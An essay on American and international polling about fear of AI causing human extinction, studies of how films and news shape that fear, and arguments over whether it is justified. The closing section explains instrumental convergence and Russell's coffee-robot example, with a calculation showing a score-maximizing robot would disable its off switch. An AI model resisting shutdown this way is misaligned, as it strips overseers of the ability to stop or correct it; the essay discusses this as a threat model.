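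In October 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News about two separate fears, being ruled by AI and being destroyed by it. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity. So at least one in ten thought a loss of control likely but thought destruction unlikely or weren't sure about it.

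### One question since 2023

Our World in Data points out that few pollsters have repeated the same question about AI for long, which makes it hard to track changes in opinion. YouGov is an exception. Since April 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on ...".

In YouGov's first poll, of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. The total was 43% in a November 2023 poll of 1,989 adults. It had fallen to 37% by March 2025, but YouGov (2025) found that it had risen back to 43% by late June. In YouGov's (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens, from 31 March to 2 April 2026, it was 45%.

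Three years of very rapid progress in AI had therefore left the total about where it began. The last two polls each have a margin of error of about four points, so the rise from 43% to 45% could easily be chance. The fall to 37% is probably too large for that, though YouGov doesn't explain it. The most worried group changed less, from 19% very concerned in the first poll to 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026. (The AIMS survey shows a clearer rise in fear, but it began in 2021 and asks about harm in general.)

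More people may also have become unsure, as 18% chose "not sure" in April 2026, compared with 11% in November 2023. Among people who gave an opinion, concern rose from about 48% to 54%, a bigger change but still not much larger than the margin of error.

### Liberals became more worried

Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, which the totals don't show. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

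The national total was still 45% in April 2026, so either much of the liberal increase came after that or other people had become less worried by then. Some of the gap between the parties already existed early in 2026, when YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

Other polls from autumn 2026 show a similar divide. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. But the divide is smaller on some questions about extinction. In a September poll for Politico, equal shares of Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's 2024 voters thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. Clearer Thinking, which compared 16 worries about AI, found that political alignment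 had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern.

One plausible reason for the change is that President Trump has promoted AI and dismissed warnings about extinction. Liberals may have come to see AI as the project of a president and companies they distrust. If so, the rise in their fear supports the explanation that people fear AI because they distrust its owners. Anxiety about humanity's evolutionary status does not easily explain the rise, because AI became more capable for liberals and conservatives alike. That anxiety could still be part of the fear that both groups already had in 2023.

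### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, as SmarterArticles recounts, a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading US companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Several pollsters conducted surveys around this time.

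Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to "two-thirds". The total was 70% among Harris voters and 60% among Trump voters. About half of respondents believed that AI leaders who give such warnings are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

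Landymore (2026) adds in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 22% saw very little or no risk. His headline overstates the poll result, since people were asked to judge a risk, not whether they were terrified. In April, YouGov let people pick any number of words to describe their feelings about AI, and 54% picked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and only 23% "scared".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is closer to the uprising scenario than most questions about extinction, because the AI has to act by itself. But it also includes harm that isn't a revolt, such as a program deleting a hospital's records because of an error.

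The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September. In it, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 11% weren't concerned at all.

A week later, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published a poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern was job losses,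 including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody".

It's hard to tell how much the warnings changed people's minds, because most of these pollsters hadn't asked the same question shortly before. Quinnipiac did repeat a question, and in late September 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. There is no sign of a general panic, though people could have become more worried about extinction without changing their view of daily life.

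### How 73% and 27% can both be right

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), published in the online magazine The Argument in June 2026, reports that 27% of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Next to Quinnipiac's 73%, this looks like a 46-point drop over the summer.

A person can be very concerned that AI will wipe out humanity and still think it unlikely. A nurse who puts the chance at 5% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, because 5% is a lot when it includes her children. She could also truthfully tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely.

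| Poll | When and who | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026; 1,099 citizens | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| SmarterArticles, on the Yahoo News poll | October 2025; 1,770 adults | AI is very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
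| The Express Tribune, on the Politico poll | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; adults | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten survival | 73% |

The Quinnipiac question is easier to agree with. It asks about concern, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The phrase "could potentially" hedges twice. It also asks about a threat to humanity's survival, which is less than extinction because humanity can survive a threat, as it has survived nuclear weapons so far. Apart from the wording, The Argument's sample left out adults who aren't registered to vote, and its interviews took place three months before the warnings of September.

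Comparing Quinnipiac with YouGov helps to separate some of these causes, because both asked about concern. Quinnipiac's figure was 28 points higher. YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's sample gave no answer. Among people with an opinion, about 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, so the "not sure" option could account for roughly eight points of the gap. The other 20 must come from some mixture of the softer wording, the different methods and the six months between the polls.

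Polls that ask whether AI is "likely" to destroy humanity don't give consistent results either. Almost twice as many people thought so in the Yahoo News poll as in The Argument's poll eight months later. In April 2023, 44% of YouGov's sample thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity. Compared with the Yahoo News and YouGov results, 27% looks low. "Destroy humanity" might suggest a ruined civilization with survivors, and "somewhat likely" is a fairly modest claim. Nobody has tested whether these wordings explain the difference.

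Some changes of wording hardly affect poll results. People criticized YouGov's first poll because an earlier question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens from 7 to 11 April 2023. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then listed AI among nine possible causes and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned.

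That second poll also gives a reason not to take the 46% too literally. A quarter of the sample was at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and one in ten was concerned about all nine causes. Before YouGov named any causes, only 43% said they were concerned about human extinction, yet 66% were then concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. This is inconsistent, because anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction. Naming a danger seems to create some of the concern, or at least to remind people of it.

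Measuring the effect of the wording properly would take an experiment. A pollster could give the Quinnipiac question to a random half of one sample and The Argument's question to the other half, on the same day and with the same "not sure" option. Until someone does this, it seems safe to say that most Americans see some danger to human survival, and that somewhere between a quarter and a half think destruction is likely.

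### Figures from other countries

Comparisons between countries need even more care, because pollsters often ask different questions. In Britain, YouGov (2026) asked on 10 September whether AI ending all human life is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone might call a 5% chance realistic but not likely, so a British answer of "realistic" doesn't mean the same as an American answer of "likely". YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry has been growing in Britain too.

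In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life, not about extinction. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The figure was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Americans therefore seem unusually worried about AI, and their answers about extinction are probably a poor guide to what the rest of the world thinks.

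### Deepfakes, jobs and privacy

Americans worry about many other effects of AI more than about extinction. YouGov's survey in April 2026 asked about 15 of them, with each person seeing a random ten, and asked about the end of the human race separately. This is a selection:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% |
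| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 23% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 27% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 50% | 28% |
| Power concentrated in technology companies | 46% | 28% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| Stronger social biases | 37% | 28% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% |

Human extinction ranked last among the 16 worries. Twice as many people were very concerned about social biases, which ranked just above it. Deepfakes are already common, so people can worry about them without having a theory about the future.

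Many people seem to expect AI to eliminate jobs without affecting their own. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that in June 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. But in YouGov's April survey, only 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI.

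When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. More than 33% may fear autonomous AI, since someone can fear both and still be more concerned about humans. The result does suggest that fewer people are mainly concerned about a robot revolt than about human misuse of AI, even among threats to humanity as a whole.

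One reason may be that many people don't think AI can act by itself. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Anyone who believes this has no reason to expect a rebellion, but still has reason to worry about who gives the orders. Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust of AI's owners therefore seems to be a bigger part of the public's fear than scales measuring fear of robots suggest, although neither result shows that the distrust causes the fear.

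People trust humans more than AI to make decisions about deadly force. When YouGov asked which they trusted more, 53% chose US military leaders and 3% chose the military's AI systems.

In YouGov's April survey, 40% said that some AI systems were already conscious or would definitely or probably become so. Since 45% were concerned about extinction, at least some of them must fear machines that they don't expect to be conscious.

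More people expected AI to surpass them. In the same survey, 10% thought AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it very or somewhat likely to become so. Gallup found that Americans still rated AI below people on every task it had asked about in both 2023 and 2026. Most of the public still sees being surpassed as something that may happen later. YouGov could check whether those who expect it are also more afraid of extinction, because the same people answered both questions. A link wouldn't prove that hurt pride causes the fear, since a smarter machine is also harder to stop.

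### Likely, but not a top issue

In The Argument's June poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it as one of their top two issues.

Pessimists made up 27% of voters, but pessimists who named AI made up only about 2%. That is roughly 7% of pessimists, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (these are estimates from rounded figures). Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have almost no effect on whether someone treats it as a leading political issue. Most of the voters who named AI must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres.

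Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that a danger remains theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Before the ruling was overturned, polls showed that the move would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt the Republicans. In YouGov's April survey, 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work or pay to AI, which suggests that most people haven't felt such effects from it.

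Timing could also explain some of the gap. Voters who expect extinction centuries from now have good reason to worry more about paying rent. In April 2023, 51% of YouGov's sample thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, from any cause, but only 18% thought so about the next ten. People may also leave AI off the list because they see no way to vote on it. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and Theusch said he could do nothing to control it.

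Many people may not believe what they tell pollsters, since calling extinction likely has no consequences for them. In the Yahoo News poll, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. But using a chatbot doesn't prove that someone's fear is insincere, since one person's refusal to use it wouldn't make humanity any safer. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Age may explain some of that difference, because young people were also more concerned than old people.

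The title of Jain's article claims that these voters "don't care", but the poll doesn't show that. A voter who could pick only two issues might choose prices and healthcare and still rank AI third. The poll also predates September's warnings, and AI may have moved up the list since.

### What people want done

Americans agree much more about safety rules than about extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed this. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports from the same poll that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

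Earlier polls in 2026 found similar majorities. In YouGov's April survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In March, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government wasn't doing enough, up from 69% in April 2025.

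In Quinnipiac's sample, 86% supported safety standards and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% supported the standards without that concern. That group may have been thinking of deepfakes or privacy.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives offered. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. In Politico's poll, which contrasted a pause with continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe.

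The institute's figure is about twice Quinnipiac's, even though both questions made stopping depend on safety. People who want AI to slow down will probably support a pause only when a poll offers nothing milder. That fits the CBS News finding that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

Arguments for and against a pause seem to affect support less than the options offered. In April 2023, YouGov asked random groups about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it cited technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also included their critics' reply. YouGov's first poll that month, shortly after the leaders published their open letter, had found 69% support, so the news may have influenced people more than the wording did.

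The parties disagree more about pausing AI development than about standards. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Landymore reports that 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters wanted development to continue for its benefits. Trump opposes slowing down, but slightly more of his voters wanted a pause than wanted development to continue.

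People also want humans to make the final decisions. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters like hiring, loans or parole.

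## Do films, news and culture create the fear?

Ron Theusch, the truck driver in the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator* when he talked about AI. Goode notes that journalists often mention the films' Skynet too, sometimes to make a story more alarming and sometimes to mock people who take the danger seriously. Many people conclude that the films cause the fear.

Fearful people may choose to watch robot films, so finding that viewers of these films are more afraid isn't enough to show that the films create the fear. The ideal test would randomly assign people to watch either robot films or other films for years, which is hardly practical. Researchers have instead asked people what they have seen, or run short experiments that can't pick up slow effects. Researchers also lack a proper control group, because almost everyone already knows roughly what happens in *The Terminator*.

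### Killer robots and film fans

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran one of the few experiments on this question, published in 2018 as "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?" It concerned autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare the public.

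Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. They tested whether the label "killer robots" changed people's answers. They also asked half the sample about the films first, to see whether a reminder of science fiction made people more hostile to the weapons.

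The two explain on the politics site Good Authority that neither the label nor the reminder significantly affected the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. When people gave reasons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. In a separate blog post, Carpenter argues that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever campaigners call them.

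The fans' opposition could reflect the kind of person who watches such films. But that doesn't explain the effect of the reminder, because fans didn't choose which questions came first. Films may therefore influence people who know them very well, although results for one part of a sample are often unreliable. The experiment is also weak evidence about fear of revolt, since someone can object to a missile that picks its own target without expecting it to attack its owners.

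Horstmann and Krämer (2019) asked about revolt more directly in *Great Expectations*. They gave 433 people, mostly young and well educated, a list of 25 fictional robots and asked which ones they remembered. They counted nine of the robots as bad, including HAL and the Terminator, and eight as good, including R2-D2 and Wall-E. They left out the replicants of *Blade Runner* and the hosts of *Westworld*, about whom people had mixed feelings. The participants also rated 12 statements based on science fiction plots, such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans".

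People who knew more bad fictional robots were more likely to expect trouble from real ones. Each extra robot was associated with a score about 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale, so someone who knew all nine would score about 0.7 points higher than someone who knew none. That difference is noticeable, but people's experience of robots, real and fictional, explained only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The average answer was 2.62, slightly on the "disagree" side.

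Knowing about bad robots from fiction had no clear link with general anxiety about humanoid robots, which was much more closely linked to whether people liked technology. Perhaps films lead people to expect certain plots without making them afraid. But Horstmann and Krämer acknowledge that a single survey can't show cause and effect. They also asked their questions in a fixed order, so the list of robots may have made people think of those plots.

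### When film robots reassure

Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 people aged 60 to 86 to name up to three films with a robot in them. Those who named more films were less anxious about robots. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, this seemed to be true even when the robots they remembered weren't friendly. People also had more positive attitudes toward robots if the ones they recalled looked human or had aroused their sympathy.

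This result is the opposite of what we would expect if films simply taught people to fear robots. But the number of films someone can name is a crude measure of how many they have seen, and people who like robots probably remember more films about them. Everyone in the sample named at least one film, so there was no comparison group of people who could name none.

Sundar's team wanted to know whether older people would accept robots as carers, but a person can happily let a robot fetch a glass of water and still expect machines to take over one day. In an earlier study described by Penn State, older people were comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers but worried about losing control of the social order to them.

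Psychologists have also shown people a whole film. Those who watched one with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer idea of what humanoids are than those who watched something else. People with a clearer idea tended to have a warmer attitude toward humanoids, not a more fearful one. But showing people one film can't reveal the effect of a lifetime of films, and a sympathetic robot may affect viewers differently from the Terminator.

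### "I haven't seen Terminator"

Films may influence what people can imagine more than what they believe. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half of them before ChatGPT came out and half in 2024 and 2025. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

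The students easily described bad futures, often taken from films. One answered "Like the Matrix!" without explaining further. Their good futures were mostly vague, such as better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

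Most students didn't expect these futures to happen, or put them 100 to 200 years away. They typically thought science fiction exaggerates a real problem. Only six called it completely unrealistic and only two highly realistic. A few reacted against the gloom of the films and became more positive about AI. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools such as ChatGPT, and talked more about misinformation and jobs.

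Many people mention *The Terminator* when a pollster or journalist asks about AI, perhaps because it is the easiest example to think of. Even someone who is mainly afraid of losing their job may mention it. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people can dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film.

Not all the bad futures were violent. One student pictured people sitting at home all day with nothing useful left to do, as in *WALL-E*. This fear is closer to the status hypothesis than the fear of an uprising is, but fearing uselessness is different from minding that something else is cleverer. None of these studies tested whether films make people care more about humanity's rank.

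### Headlines about extinction

News is easier to experiment with than films because a headline takes seconds to read. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

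Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so they would all sound alike. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

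The headlines about existential risks made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31. That rise could be chance, given how many tests the researchers ran.

The results for present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, the same headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing them. In the second, people thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result was borderline and didn't appear in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

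So there is little sign that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias or misinformation. In comments to the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that talk about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. The distraction could still happen in newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, whereas someone filling in a survey can rate every danger highly.

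These experiments show that news can increase fear of AI, at least for a few minutes. But a quarter of a point is a small change, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't report whether it lasted.

Longer articles may have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views of AI's effect on society had shifted than if they hadn't, which is very strong evidence of a change. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed.

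The result was inconclusive on the question closest to the uprising scenario, whether humans might lose control of AI. The team compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so some of the change may have come from answering questions about AI twice.

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some written as if the systems had minds and some not. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. After a single session, describing AI as if it had a mind made no substantial difference to people's opinions, though critics often blame such language for public confusion. An article's claims about the danger seem to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

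A warning can also worry people without leading them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction hasn't produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits The Argument's poll, in which hardly any of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue.

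### An evening at Harvard

People at a live talk hear a much longer warning about AI than a headline can give. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Soares also took questions from the audience.

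For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

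| How much people already knew about the arguments | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before. Newcomers changed their views the most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means very little.

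The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate before it began was 50.5%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer to a similar question was 16.2% and the median was 5%. We therefore can't infer from the Harvard results how a typical American would react to the same talk. The study also had no comparison group and no follow-up poll a month later. One of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who have just listened to him for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

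Even so, I'd expect a friendly audience to be the easiest to move, and most of this one stayed where it was.

### Did the warnings of 2026 cause the rise in worry?

Nobody has shown that a particular warning or incident made people more worried in 2026. Most polls taken around the September warnings had no recent result to compare with, and answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question about daily life changed little.

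The difference between liberals and conservatives is also hard to explain by warnings alone. Concern about extinction rose mainly among liberals, but it should have risen in both groups if a researcher's resignation had frightened the whole country. The two groups may have heard different news or trusted different people. They may also have been reacting to improvements in AI, or to stories about lost jobs and new data centres, during the same months.

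A poll can show that worry rose after an event, but not that the event caused the rise. Worry can also lead to warnings, because editors publish more of them when readers are already worried. Asking people whether they have heard a warning doesn't solve this, since worried people probably follow AI news more closely.

If a big story broke during a survey, pollsters could learn more by comparing people interviewed the day before with similar people interviewed the day after. They would also need to survey again a few weeks later, because some effects of news may fade quickly. Support for a pause seems to have faded within weeks of the technology leaders' open letter in 2023.

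### Does Japan love robots?

If stories and beliefs shape the fear, it should vary between cultures. The usual example is that people in Japan love robots while people in the West fear them, and this supposed contrast has several explanations.

One explanation is religious. In Shinto, spirits can inhabit trees, as well as rocks and other things Westerners would call lifeless, so a machine that seems alive may be less shocking. Some Buddhists draw a similar conclusion, and Mori, who proposed the uncanny valley, wrote a book called *The Buddha in the Robot*. Christianity, by contrast, reserves the creation of life for God.

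Another explanation is that Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, the robot hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in the 1950s, while Americans had the Terminator. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) describes Astro Boy as a cuddly character who helps humans fight for peace.

Frédéric Kaplan argued in his 2004 article "Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?" that Westerners use machines to work out what is special about people, so a machine that does something human forces them to reconsider. In Japan, he thought, machines don't seem to pose that challenge. If he was right, Japanese people should feel less distinctiveness threat than Westerners, and androids should bother them less.

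But Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Christoph Bartneck in which Japanese participants disliked androids more than Americans did, and a 2014 study by Haring and colleagues in which Japanese participants disliked them more than Australians did. The Japanese comments that Kamide's team collected also included worries about human identity, which Kaplan's theory wouldn't predict.

Karl MacDorman, Sandosh Vasudevan and Chin-Chang Ho found few differences between American and Japanese attitudes to robots, whether they asked people directly or used implicit tests, which measure how quickly people associate one idea with another. Nomura's survey does support the usual contrast, as British people were more negative than Japanese. The answer may depend on the kind of robot, since someone can like robots in general and still dislike ones that pass for human.

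"East" and "West" aren't very useful categories either. Yogeeswaran's team cites a study in which Chinese participants had more negative attitudes to robots than Americans. Yet in Pew's 2025 survey, worry about AI was lowest in South Korea.

Even a clear difference between Japan and America wouldn't show which explanation was right, because the two countries differ in religion, comics, experience of robots and much else. Comparing people within Japan would be more informative. If Astro Boy caused the difference, Japanese people who grew up reading the comics should be fonder of robots than those who didn't.

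### Robot films in four countries

Bode's team surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–23. The researchers described four kinds of story about AI in war and asked which had most influenced people's thinking. In every country the most common choice was dominance, in which AI provides smarter weapons. Uprising generally came second, but it had little influence in Japan, where 34% said none of the stories had influenced them.

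The Japanese respondents were still mostly negative about AI weapons. Many gave pacifist reasons, such as opposition to all war. Bode and colleagues conclude that a country's comfort with robots in homes and hospitals doesn't necessarily extend to armed ones. In a 2020 Ipsos poll they cite, 59% of Japanese people opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 55% of Americans.

India is the more surprising case. Over a quarter of the Indian respondents named films or other works when asked what the four stories had left out, and some of those films, such as *Robot* and *Ra-One*, have uprising plots. But the Indian respondents were the most positive about AI in war, and in the Ipsos poll India was the only country where a majority supported autonomous weapons.

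If uprising stories were the main cause of hostility to armed robots, Indians should have been more hostile than the Japanese. Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and Bode's team didn't analyse the answers statistically. Japanese respondents were also much more likely to say they were unsure, which may partly reflect a habit of avoiding strong answers in surveys.

In all four countries, many people worried that humans would use AI for bad purposes or that it would malfunction. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator may have less influence than people assume.

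## Is the fear justified?

Machines might rise up regardless of whether people learned to expect it from films, the news or their own pride. Some scientists think they won't, and that people who fear it are projecting human nature onto machines. The only highly intelligent species we know cares a lot about rank, so we assume that anything else intelligent would too.

### Horns and elephants

*We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), calls the robot uprising a myth. Pinker thinks people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved by competing with each other, but engineers who build an intelligent machine don't need to give it that wish.

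In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador expect them to have no such instinct and to serve whatever goals we set.

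LeCun and Zador ask what we would believe about intelligence and dominance if we had evolved from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans, which are also very intelligent, mostly live alone. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

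This is a good argument against expecting a machine like Radius in *R.U.R.*, who wants to rule people for its own sake. It is a weaker argument against expecting any conflict between machines and people. Even without natural selection, an owner might give an expensive machine a drive to survive in order to protect it, as the makers of the robot in Asimov's "Runaround" did. Language models also learn from human writing, so they could pick up human habits without evolving them. And a machine that serves whatever goal we set will be unsafe if the goal is unsafe.

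LeCun and Zador expected people to turn AI into weapons. They wrote that armies of superintelligent robots might even fight a third world war, but they thought the robots would be following human orders.

### Fetching the coffee

The best-known reply is instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). They argued that machines with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* lists the usual three: staying in existence, keeping the same goals and securing resources. More computers would help both a machine whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to count grains of sand, and neither could pursue its goal while switched off.

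Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on.

Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it sets out at once, its expected score is 0.95. If it first disables its off switch, with a 1% chance of damaging itself and failing, its expected score is 0.99. A robot that simply maximizes its expected score will disable the switch, even if it isn't conscious, hates no one and doesn't mind taking orders.

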